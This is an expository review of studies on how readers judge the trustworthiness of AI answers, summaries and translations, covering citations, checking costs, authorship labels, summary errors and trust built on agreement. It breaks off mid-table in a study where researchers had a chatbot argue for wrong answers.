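Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how much citations add to trust. In March 2024, 303 people recruited online each typed in ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some one and some five. About half of those who saw citations got "valid" links, which were the top results of a web search for the answer's text. The rest got random links taken from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants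 could see the web address only by moving the mouse over the number.

The researchers attached even the valid links after ChatGPT had answered, so ChatGPT had not used them as sources. The paper reports no check that the linked pages supported the answers.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Citations raised trust by a statistically significant amount, but by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one and five was far from significant. Ding and colleagues analysed the 3,040 ratings as though each came from a different person, but each participant supplied about ten, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

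The evidence that random citations increase trust is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. According to the abstract, the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". In the main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but random citations reduced that gain by 0.27. This implies that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with none, a gap small enough to be chance. The only direct comparison covers answers whose random citations participants had looked at. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38).

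Random citations also seem unlikely to have reduced trust by as much as 0.27 points, because participants looked at a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (just under 10%). In the other answers, they saw only bracketed numbers, which looked the same whether or not the links were relevant. If a tenth of the answers with random citations lost about 0.6 points because people noticed the problem, the group's average would fall by only 0.06. Much of the measured penalty may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups.

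Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had looked at. Ding and colleagues suggest that doubt led people to check, though seeing an irrelevant address could also have created doubt. People who looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next few answers any less.

Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral tested the effect of false links more directly in a large randomized experiment in 2025, with participants chosen to represent the US population. Reference links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Highlighting that showed how confident the system was in its statements made people less willing to trust and share the information, whether the confidence shown was high or low. People may have taken any mention of confidence as a reminder that the system could be wrong, which would explain why even high confidence didn't reassure them.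 Readers of the brain-stimulation article similarly distrusted findings that seemed tentative.

### Preferences for answers with more citations

People also favor citations when they compare answers to their own questions. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on a public website in spring 2025. Visitors typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and voted for the answer they preferred. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how differences between the two answers related to the vote. This model converts the outcomes of paired contests into odds of winning.

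The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage on the study's standardized scale therefore raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55% (odds of e^0.209, or 1.23 to 1). The coefficient for length was 0.334, which corresponds to about 58%.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to compare each claim with the page cited for it. Votes rose with the number of citations that supported their claims (0.285) and almost as much with the number of irrelevant citations (0.273). If voters had been opening the links, the gap would probably have been larger. However, the researchers stress that these are correlations, and voters may have liked answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons, such as covering more ground. The language model may also have misclassified some citations.

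Voters did not seem to simply count references. AI systems that reasoned at length before answering tended to win more often, even though they cited fewer sources than similar systems that didn't reason at length, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages. Voters also seemed to care what the sources were. Answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media tended to get slightly more votes, while those that cited Wikipedia tended to get slightly fewer. When the researchers read some of the rejected answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too out of date for questions about recent news. In those cases, voters may have been right to prefer a less prestigious source.

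A vote also doesn't establish that an answer is accurate. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the questions had no single correct answer.

### When checking is worth the trouble

It is tempting to conclude that people who don't open links are careless, but checking takes time and most answers don't matter much. A reader does better to check when

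chance of an error × chance of finding it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose the manager reads in her summary that the company can leave its current warehouse with six months' notice. She thinks there is a 4% chance that this is wrong. If it is, she has a 90% chance of finding the mistake by looking up the clause in the report, and finding it would save €5,000 in rent. The check is worth 0.04 × 0.9 × €5,000, or €180. It would take fifteen minutes of her time, which costs €15, so she should look. Even if the chance of an error were only 0.5%, the check would be worth €22.50. But if the chance were 4% and a mistake would cost only €200, the check would be worth €7.20, and she should skip it.

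If she couldn't read the report's language, she would have almost no chance of finding the error, and only a different kind of check, such as paying someone who can read it, could be worthwhile.

Moving the mouse over a citation takes two seconds. If it gives her a 5% chance of finding the mistake about the lease, it is worth €10, so she should do it. But she would miss the mistake 95% of the time, and she could easily come away feeling that she had checked.

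Citations make a text easier to check, because the reader no longer has to search for sources. They also make errors seem less likely, which gives the reader less reason to check. If the second effect is larger, adding citations could lead readers to check less.

People rarely click on the links in AI search summaries. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when the page had no summary.

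Not clicking could still be sensible. Suppose a check takes two minutes, which the user values at €1, the summary has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the check would reveal half of the errors. Checking is then worthwhile only if finding an error would save the user more than €20, and a mistake about an actor's age would rarely cost anyone that much. The Pew figures don't include what was at stake in each search, so we can't use them to determine whether people clicked more when it mattered. People can also check in other ways, such as running another search, and they sometimes click for reasons other than checking.

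Interviews suggest that many people make roughly this trade-off knowingly. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes two small interview studies of 20 and 53 people who use AI to follow the news. All 20 people in the smaller study preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. They knew the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes. They used chatbots to get a basic understanding of a topic and still turned to established outlets for deeper research or high-stakes stories, as the rule recommends.

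These are people's own accounts of their habits, and the samples are too small to represent news readers in general. The rule also depends on estimates that are hard for readers to make. They have to guess how likely an error is before they check, and the text itself may influence that guess. CJR reports earlier research in which AI systems often sounded certain when they were wrong and tentative when they were right.

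Instead of checking the answers, some participants in the smaller study scanned the citations for names such as the *New York Times* or CNN, often without clicking. They reasoned that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. This works only if the answer reports CNN correctly. In tests by the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia, chatbots misattributed quotations and invented links. A familiar name in a citation therefore shows at most that a good source exists. Looking up the outlet elsewhere, as fact-checkers do in *lateral reading*, would at least establish whether it is what it seems.

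Even a reader who opens every link and confirms every figure in an AI summary could miss what nobody had reported. One study previewed at the same event found that Google's AI summaries were shorter and less specific for questions about places with little local news, and relied heavily on large databases.

Readers also have more reason to trust a citation when many other people read the same text. If each reader of a published article has a 10% chance of checking a particular reference, the chance that at least one of 50 readers will check it is over 99%. A writer who invents references therefore risks being caught, and other readers benefit from that risk without checking anything themselves, provided that whoever finds the problem makes it known. A chatbot usually writes its answer for one person, so at the same rate there is a 90% chance that nobody checks the reference.

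### Guessing whether a machine wrote it

Some readers first ask whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The question is useful only if they can tell which it was, and if human and machine writing tend to differ in quality.

For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. The researchers took abstracts from machine-learning papers written before ChatGPT came out. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, edit each abstract and also write a new one from the rest of the paper. Each participant rated three abstracts on different papers. About half the participants knew how each abstract had been produced, and the rest had to guess.

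The 33 participants who guessed were moderately confident but did no better than chance. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three options. They recognized only 3 of the 33 abstracts the model had written alone and attributed 20 of them to a human alone.

Participants' explanations show how the cues misled them. One took an abstract's lack of results as a sign of machine writing, but a person had written it. Another praised an abstract as the work of a well-educated researcher who clearly understood the problem, but the model had written all of it. Others attributed a person's awkward phrasing to a machine.

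According to the paper's summary, participants' beliefs about authorship significantly shaped how they evaluated the abstracts. However, these beliefs did not significantly affect trust. On a scale from −2 to +2, average trust was 0.44 for abstracts that participants thought a machine had written, 0.32 for those they thought a human had written and 0.19 for those they thought a machine had edited. None of these averages differed significantly from zero.

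The evidence for an effect on other qualities is weak too. Akpinar and colleagues describe a preference for human authorship because abstracts that readers believed to be human-written had average scores significantly above zero for clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness. But this doesn't test whether those averages differed from the averages for abstracts believed to be machine-written, which scored slightly higher on clarity (0.59 against 0.53). The researchers also acknowledge that readers may have credited a human because they liked the abstract.

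### When the reader is told

Telling participants how each abstract had been produced went with higher trust.

| How the abstract was produced | Average trust when readers guessed | Average trust when readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Model alone | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself may matter more for trust than whether a machine was involved, even for abstracts written entirely by the model. The averages support this conclusion only for the other two kinds of abstract. For abstracts written by the model alone, trust rose by only 0.03, although it became significantly different from zero.

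Knowing the origin also affected which version people chose. After rating an abstract, participants saw all three versions for the same paper and picked a favorite. Of those who knew which was which, 55% chose the edited version, while no version had a significant lead among those who didn't know. Both groups saw the same text, so the preference for edited abstracts seems to come largely from the label. Participants may have liked the idea of combining a researcher's knowledge with a machine's fluency.

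Participants also chose the version they had just rated less often than expected, 22% of the time rather than 33%. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that reading it closely had exposed its weaknesses. If that is right, some of people's confidence in a text may come from not having read it closely.

Most earlier research found that AI labels reduce trust. Akpinar and colleagues cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organizations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI. They also review studies in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned where the answers came from, and rated identical texts more favorably when labeled "Human" than when labeled "AI". In one study, the label made readers consider the writer less qualified and less hardworking but did not change their trust in the quality of the text.

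The difference may come from the group without labels. In most of the earlier studies, readers who saw no label probably had little reason to think about machines. Akpinar and colleagues asked their unlabeled group to guess who had written each abstract, and those participants' comments show that they looked for signs of AI. A "human" or "edited" label would relieve that suspicion, whereas an "AI" label would create suspicion in a reader who had none. The participants were also unusual in that all of them had used language models. As more people come to suspect machine involvement in everything they read, the new result may become the more typical one, but no experiment here tests that.

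None of these ratings shows whether an "AI" label makes readers' judgments more accurate. If readers trust all machine-written text less by the same amount, they accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the system is wrong about the subject, which readers can't learn from the label.

Readers also depend on writers to label text honestly, since even specialists could not detect the model's abstracts by reading them. If disclosure makes readers trust writers less, the writers with the most to lose have a reason to leave the label off, so a reader can't assume that unlabeled text was written by a person.

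## Judging a summary or translation without the original

A reader who has only a summary can't see whether it matches the document it condenses, even if she knows who wrote it and with what software. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) apply this point to machine translation (MT) in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. Translation researchers distinguish *fluency*, or how natural a text sounds, from *adequacy*, or how faithful it is to the original. A reader can judge fluency largely from the translation alone. But a fluent translation may omit something, reverse a relation or change a name, and she may have no way to notice.

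An unfaithful translation can be clearer than the original. Gain and colleagues give the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. If a translator writes that it was Mohan's, the sentence becomes clearer, but the reader can't see that the translator made a choice. Sometimes grammar forces the choice. English often leaves a person's gender open, for example, while many other languages require the translator to mark it. The reader can't tell whether a detail like this comes from the source or from the rules of her own language.

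### Three summaries of the same report

Suppose the consultants' report on the warehouse ends with these four sentences:

> Moving the warehouse to Almere would save about €2 million a year. Deliveries would stop for a week, but only if the move happened before Christmas. The current staff are willing to transfer. The owner of the Almere site has since let it to another company.

Three people each write a summary for the manager.

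| Summary | Text |
|---|---|
| A | The move to Almere would save about €2 million a year, and staff would transfer. Deliveries would stop for a week only if the company moved before Christmas. However, the owner has now let the site to someone else. |
| B | The move to Almere would save about €2 million a year, and staff would transfer. Deliveries would stop for a week unless the company moved before Christmas. However, the owner has now let the site to someone else. |
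| C | The move to Almere would save about €2 million a year, and staff would transfer. Deliveries would stop for a week only if the company moved before Christmas. |

Summary A is faithful. Summary B reverses the condition by replacing "only if" with "unless". Summary C leaves out the deciding fact, that the company can't have the site. All three are grammatical and specific, and C may read best because it is shorter and doesn't end with an awkward "however". A manager who relied on C could spend a month planning a move to a building that is already occupied.

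Someone who has run a warehouse in December might find B odd. She might also ask, from experience, whether the site is still free, but nothing in C gives her a reason to.

### Which errors leave a trace on the page

Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the wrong material came from. For a reader without the original, it is more useful to sort them by whether anything on the page could reveal the error. Most of the examples below come from two studies of AI systems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, journalists judged chatbots' answers about the news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared news articles with the summaries web browsers generated from them.

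| Error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Copilot named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died in April | Careful reading |
| Implausible addition | Gemini included "fentanyl-related items" among the goods on which Donald Trump had put tariffs | General knowledge |
| Plausible addition or alteration | A summary of an article on Trump's trial in Manhattan mentioned a case in Michigan that the article didn't discuss | The original |
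| Changed emphasis | An article began with a fire that was under control, but the summaries began with the fire breaking out | The original |
| Omission | Summary C of the warehouse report | The original |

Readers do not always read carefully enough to notice a contradiction. None of the three evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study reported the one in the answer about the UNESCO charter. A reader who knows the subject well may also notice a plausible addition, but nothing in the text itself would reveal it.

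The harm an error does has little to do with how easy it is to notice. Few people would act on Copilot's answer about the pope, because most would see that something was wrong with it. The omission in summary C is much more harmful, and readers can't detect it from the summary alone.

### Ratings with and without the original

Researchers can measure what readers miss by having the same people judge a text first without the original and then with it. Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, did this with 222 English film and product reviews that Google Translate, Bing and Amazon had translated into Croatian or Serbian. The annotators were computational linguistics researchers and students who were native speakers of the target language and fluent in English. They first read only the translations and marked whatever they could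 not understand. About two weeks later, they compared the translations with the English and marked whatever had changed in meaning.

The second reading turned up 1,963 words with a major change of meaning. The annotators had judged the same words as follows when they had only the translation:

| Judgement without the original | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could not understand it | 885 | 45% |
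| Understood it but noticed a fault of grammar or style | 490 | 25% |
| Noticed nothing wrong | 588 | 30% |

The false acceptance rate was 30%, or 55% if readers would also accept wording that seemed merely clumsy. Omissions were harder to detect, with about 70% hidden in understandable text.

Still, asking whether the text made sense helped. About 10% of all words had a major change of meaning. The counts imply that the rate was only about 4% among words that annotators had read without complaint, compared with 47% among words they could not understand. A reader who trusted only what made sense would therefore usually be right to trust it, but she would also reject some good text, since 35% of the words that annotators could not understand were correct translations.

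Popović found no type of error that occurred only in misleading passages. An ambiguous word, for example, could produce nonsense in one sentence and a sensible but false statement in another. This makes it hard to give readers a list of warning signs.

The translations date from January 2020. Current systems write more fluently, so they may make fewer errors, but readers may miss a larger share of them, though this study can't show that. The annotators were also looking for faults, which ordinary readers seldom do.

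### When readers see a better translation, or suffer from a bad one

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, mention the case to show that misplaced trust in a translation can have serious effects. In their pilot study, 89 people in the US read machine translations of the same five news passages and rated their trust in the system as they went. Only the translation of the fourth passage differed. One group read a good version, one a clumsy version and one a fluent but misleading version.

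Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation. After the misleading one it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Distrust of the clumsy passage was reasonable, because half of the people who had understood all the good translations misunderstood it. But the readers of the misleading passage had all misunderstood it too, because the researchers kept only those whose answer to a question about it matched its wrong meaning.

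The readers then saw a human translation of the same passage. Their average trust rating for the misleading version did not fall, even though the two translations conflicted. It was 3.00 before and 3.11 after, a difference well within chance. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether people understood the human translation, so some may have missed the conflict. Only 28 people saw the misleading passage, the study used only one such passage, and the readers lost nothing by getting it wrong.

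Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, attached a small consequence to mistakes. They asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations. They rated each translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place in the message, and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. In one message, the woman had stepped on letters from many languages, but the English translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages". The right picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed a wall of sticky notes.

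These visitors had the original on the screen, but many could not read it well enough to use it. People with good Spanish detected every kind of error. People with some Spanish noticed clumsy translations but not translations that changed the meaning. The 63 people with no Spanish showed no sign of noticing either kind, although English speakers who tested the material beforehand had spotted the clumsy ones.

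That last result seems to conflict with the strong reaction to clumsy text in 2018. The faults may have been milder, since one was just "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. A modest effect could also go undetected in a group of 63.

Visitors with little or no Spanish also chose the wrong picture more often when the translation pointed to it. Xiao and colleagues found that people who could not read Spanish often relied on a translation because they had no way to assess it, not because they assumed it was right. People did reconsider using the tool after suffering from an error, whereas in the earlier study a better translation alone had changed nothing. But the visitors learned immediately that they had chosen wrongly, while someone who reads a misleading summary at work may never find out that it was misleading.

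### Leaving the comparison to software

Like a reader who lacks the original, software that scores translations can fail to detect that a translation doesn't match it. COMET, a widely used program, receives the source sentence, the machine's translation and a "reference", a human translation of the same sentence. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For German-to-English translations, an unrelated German source lowered the average score only from 0.89 to 0.85, while an unrelated English reference lowered it to 0.43.

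COMET gave nearly full marks to translations unrelated to their supposed sources, provided they resembled the reference translation. Across all the language pairs, replacing the reference changed the score more than ten times as much as replacing the source did. The experiment does not show how often COMET misjudges ordinary translations, because real sources and references usually agree. But a high score is mostly evidence that a translation resembles one person's version, and that person may have chosen one reading of an ambiguous source or made a mistake.

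### How often current summaries go wrong

In February and March 2026, Xia and colleagues used three browsers to summarize each of 13,777 political news articles from 15 US outlets, producing 41,331 summaries. A language model, GPT-5.5, then split the summaries into sentences and compared each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out.

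| Browser | Sentences supported | Sentences contradicted | Sentences unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, but Comet produced the most summaries with no unsupported sentences. Edge is therefore better for a reader who wants a good general picture, and Comet for one who will act on every line.

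These figures depend on GPT-5.5's judgement. It agreed with human labels on 94% of 880 test sentences, but labelling every sentence as supported would have achieved about 81% agreement. The study also reports an F1 score of 0.91, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Two human annotators gave the same label to 87% of the sentences they both checked.

The human labels marked 163 of the 880 sentences as contradicted or unverifiable, and one of the researchers' annotators sorted them by cause.

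| Fault | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | 51 | One advocate's details of an immigration raid became the expectation of advocates and local officials |
| Overstated interpretation | 37 | The summary added that books were removed for their keywords "rather than academic merit" |
| Inaccurate wording | 27 | "Few attempts" at a reconciliation became none |
| True background missing from the article | 19 | The summary identified two stock indexes as Indian |
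| Material from elsewhere on the web page | 19 | The summary gave a location that appeared only in the title of a video |
| Invented claim | 9 | The summary added the court case in Michigan |
| Correction of the article's own mistake | 1 | The summary gave the right title of a book by Anthony Fauci |

Hardly any of these errors would stand out to someone who had not read the article. Wrong attributions, the largest group, often arose when a summary combined statements from different people. If one person said X and another said Y, the summary attributed both statements to both people, in a sentence that sounded normal. The nine invented claims appeared in nine different summaries, so one summary in ten contained one.

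At least 20 of the 163 faults, namely the true background and the corrected book title, made a summary less faithful without making it less accurate. The error rate is therefore a little too high as a measure of inaccuracy alone.

Xia and colleagues checked only the sentences that a summary contained, so omissions did not lower its score. By their method, summary B of the warehouse report would score 67%, because the report contradicts one of the summary's three sentences. Summary C would score 100%.

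A sentence-by-sentence check also misses changes of emphasis, which the researchers measured separately. The browsers toned down the anger in 56% of the articles that expressed any. They also wrote negative summaries of 8.8% of the articles that were not negative. The researchers read 159 articles that all three browsers had made more negative, and found that the summaries tended to condense the criticism and drop the context that softened it, which could happen even if every sentence was faithful.

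Edge toned down articles favorable to Republicans more often than those favorable to Democrats (53% vs. 37%). It introduced its summary as "neutral" for 6.6% of the pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of the pro-Democratic ones. A reader who saw that label without the original article could not tell how much the tone had changed.

### Why another study found more errors

In a study by the EBU and BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 questions about the news. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of answers, accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%.

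A browser summarizes one article that is already open, whereas the chatbots had to find and combine sources, some of which were old. When asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The journalists also marked answers down for missing or misleading links, and 72% of Gemini's answers had significant problems of this kind. Because they considered whether an answer gave enough context for a non-expert, they could penalize some omissions that they would have missed by checking only individual sentences.

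These findings may also be out of date. The broadcasters collected the chatbots' answers in May and June 2025, using the free versions, and the systems were improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

Much of the remaining gap comes from what each study counted. Xia and colleagues' 17% is a share of sentences, while the broadcasters' 45% is a share of whole answers. Nearly three quarters of the browsers' summaries contained at least one unsupported sentence, and the journalists found at least a minor problem in 81% of the chatbots' answers. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different standards, but they are much closer than 17% and 45%. Xia and colleagues argue that their audit corrects an overly pessimistic picture. That seems fair as far as invented facts go, but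 less so for a reader who needs every line of a summary to be right.

The press release for the broadcasters' study contains a small example of the problem the study describes. It mentions more than 3,000 responses and then gives the 45% as a share of "all AI answers" (EBU, 2025). In the full report, the percentage applies to 2,709 answers to the questions that all the broadcasters shared. The difference is probably harmless, but readers couldn't detect it from the release alone.

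### What summaries do to readers' opinions

BBC research cited in the broadcasters' report found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how much a summary can change people's views. In a preregistered experiment, with the main hypotheses recorded in advance, 2,004 participants looked at mock pages of search results on debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, an AI summary that stressed harms, or no summary. The table shows how much each kind of summary changed participants' views compared with no summary, in standard deviations.

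| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behavior | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

The two summaries left their readers' attitudes about half a standard deviation apart, a sizeable gap for a few sentences on a page that also showed ordinary search results. According to the paper's abstract, summaries shifted attitudes, intentions and support for policies, but the evidence on intentions and policy support comes almost entirely from the summaries that stressed harms. Readers also found those summaries more useful.

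The summary's position mattered less. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but position had no significant effect on intentions or support for policies.

People who knew less about an issue were more easily persuaded by a summary of its benefits, perhaps because they had less knowledge to weigh against it. Summaries of harms changed attitudes about equally regardless of how much people knew. People who trusted AI more in general were also more easily persuaded on several measures.

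A good summary should change the mind of someone who was wrong, so a change of opinion is not in itself an error. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate. But opinions on the same issues shifted in opposite directions depending on what the summary stressed, so readers did not fully correct for the selection, even with other results on the page. Readers are also least able to detect errors of emphasis and omission.

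Mistakes in a summary can damage the original's reputation as well. In the BBC's research, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. A reader who spots a mistake but has not seen the article can't tell whether the journalist or the software made it, and may distrust an accurate article.

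## Estimating reliability from what the reader already knows

Someone who reads the same source every week can judge it by its track record, one of the kinds of evidence Goldman lists. If she never learns which claims were right, she has to assess that record by comparing the claims with what she already believes. Suppose the manager gets a weekly briefing on the logistics trade, and it includes claims about ports and hauliers she deals with and has her own views on. The more often the briefing agrees with her, the more reliable it probably is, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often she is right.

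### How much agreement reveals

Take claims that are either true or false. The manager judges a share *p* of them correctly, and the briefing is right about a share *a*. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same. If their errors are independent:

agreement = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

Now suppose the briefing changes writers and its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

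| Reader's own accuracy | Agreement before the fall | Agreement after the fall | Comparisons needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | About 950 |
| 70% | 66% | 58% | About 220 |
| 90% | 82% | 66% | About 42 |

The last column assumes that she accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall (a one-sided 5% test with 80% power). It also assumes she knows exactly how often the briefing used to agree with her. At ten comparisons a week, a reader who is right 60% of the time would need almost two years to notice the fall. If she also had to estimate the old rate, she would need about 1,900 comparisons from before the change and 1,900 from after it.

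The formula can also be written as (1 − p) + (2p − 1)a, which shows why the reader's own accuracy matters so much. When the source's accuracy falls by ten points, agreement falls by eight points for a reader who is right 90% of the time, two points for one who is right 60% of the time, and not at all for one who is guessing.

To work back from agreement to the source's accuracy, she has to know her own accuracy, *p*, which people can easily overrate. Suppose she thinks she is right 90% of the time but the true figure is 70%. An excellent briefing, right 90% of the time, will agree with her on 66% of claims. She would expect the same rate from a briefing that was right only 70% of the time, so she will think this one mediocre. A reader who treats the agreement rate as the source's accuracy will also underrate the source unless she is always right herself, as Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) point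 out in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*.

She can do better by considering how sure she was of each answer. A reader who is right 60% of the time overall might be right about 90% of the claims in a quarter of the briefing and guessing at the rest. If she counts only the quarter she knows, she needs 42 comparisons, or about 170 claims in total, instead of 950. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something like this without being told to, using an *agreement-in-confidence heuristic* that gives more weight to an agreement or disagreement the surer they were of their own answer. This works only if people tend to be right when they feel sure.

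### Learning whom to trust without seeing the answers

In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. One of four virtual advisers gave an opinion, and participants could then change their answers. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and their errors were independent of the participants' errors. Only half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, but everyone saw an overall score after each block of 50 rounds.

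The accurate advisers had more influence on people's answers, even in the group without the tone. That group also rated them as more competent, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Participants gave more weight to advisers who were always right when they said they were sure than to those who sounded sure whether or not they were right. With only 23 people in each group, however, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the tone.

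Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people try each adviser before choosing one. Some participants judged dots. Others judged whether historical events, such as the first four-minute mile, happened before or after a given year, and found this task harder.

| Task | Participants' own accuracy | Agreement with the better adviser | Agreement with the worse adviser | How often they chose the better adviser |
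|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots, no feedback | 71% | 63% | 54% | 57% |
| Dates, no feedback | 59% | 55% | 52% | 45% (no clear preference) |
| Dates, with feedback | 59% | 55% | 52% | 67% |

The better adviser was right 80% of the time and the worse one about 60%. Without feedback, people in the dots group, who were right 71% of the time, could tell the two apart slightly. People in the dates group, who were right 59% of the time, could not, as one would expect from the formula when the two agreement rates are less than four points apart. But the dates group also had only 15 rounds with each adviser, while the dots group had 60, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of people's own accuracy.

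### When the reader and the source share mistakes

The formula assumes independent errors, but a reader and a source may have learned the same popular misconception or relied on the same press release. If *s* is the share of claims that both get wrong, then:

agreement = p + a − 1 + 2s

Suppose the manager is right on 90% of claims and compares two briefings. The first is right 70% of the time and repeats all of her mistakes, so *s* is 10%. The second is right 90% of the time and repeats none of them, so *s* is zero. Both agree with her 80% of the time. She could not tell from agreement alone which briefing is better, even though only the second could correct her mistakes.

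Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with another 46 people and four new advisers. They varied accuracy and agreement separately, setting each at about 80% or 60%. The inaccurate adviser who often agreed with participants endorsed five out of six of their mistakes, while the accurate adviser who often disagreed endorsed one out of six. Without feedback, people rated the agreeing advisers as more competent, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy had some effect on how far they changed their answers, but agreement had a larger effect.

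In a third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, all three advisers were equally accurate overall and agreed with participants equally often. They differed only in whether they tended to agree when the participant felt sure or unsure. People without feedback gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when they felt sure, as the heuristic predicts, though his ratings were clearly higher than those of only one other adviser. People with feedback rated him lowest. They preferred the adviser who agreed with them more often when they were unsure, and whose advice gave them more new information.

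Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found the same tendency when the adviser was software. Their 301 online participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their partner again. After answering, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. An earlier group had felt confident about the first 20 cases. For these cases, the researchers wrote three sets of predictions, all 70% accurate, that matched the earlier group's majority answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of cases. All participants then saw the same ten harder cases with the same predictions, and nobody learned which answers were right.

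On the harder cases, people who had seen full agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen 40% agreement, by about half a standard deviation. They also relied on it more when it was wrong. The majority had been confidently wrong on six of the first 20 cases, and the model that always agreed made the same six mistakes. Two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree only 58% of the time, so the model looked good largely because it shared people's errors.

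In a further experiment with 402 people, Lu and Yin varied how sure participants felt when the model agreed or disagreed with them. People normally relied on the model less after it contradicted them on a case where they felt sure, but this made no significant difference to those who had mostly agreed with the model on cases where they felt unsure. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel unsure of their own judgment may ignore a useful warning. This result is tentative because they had to drop almost a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

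### When agreement carries no information

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a follow-up with chatbots, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested students in a situation where agreement could not help them. They asked the students 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right for some students and always wrong for others.

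The third experiment had 420 students. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how often it persuaded students who had full conversations with it.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
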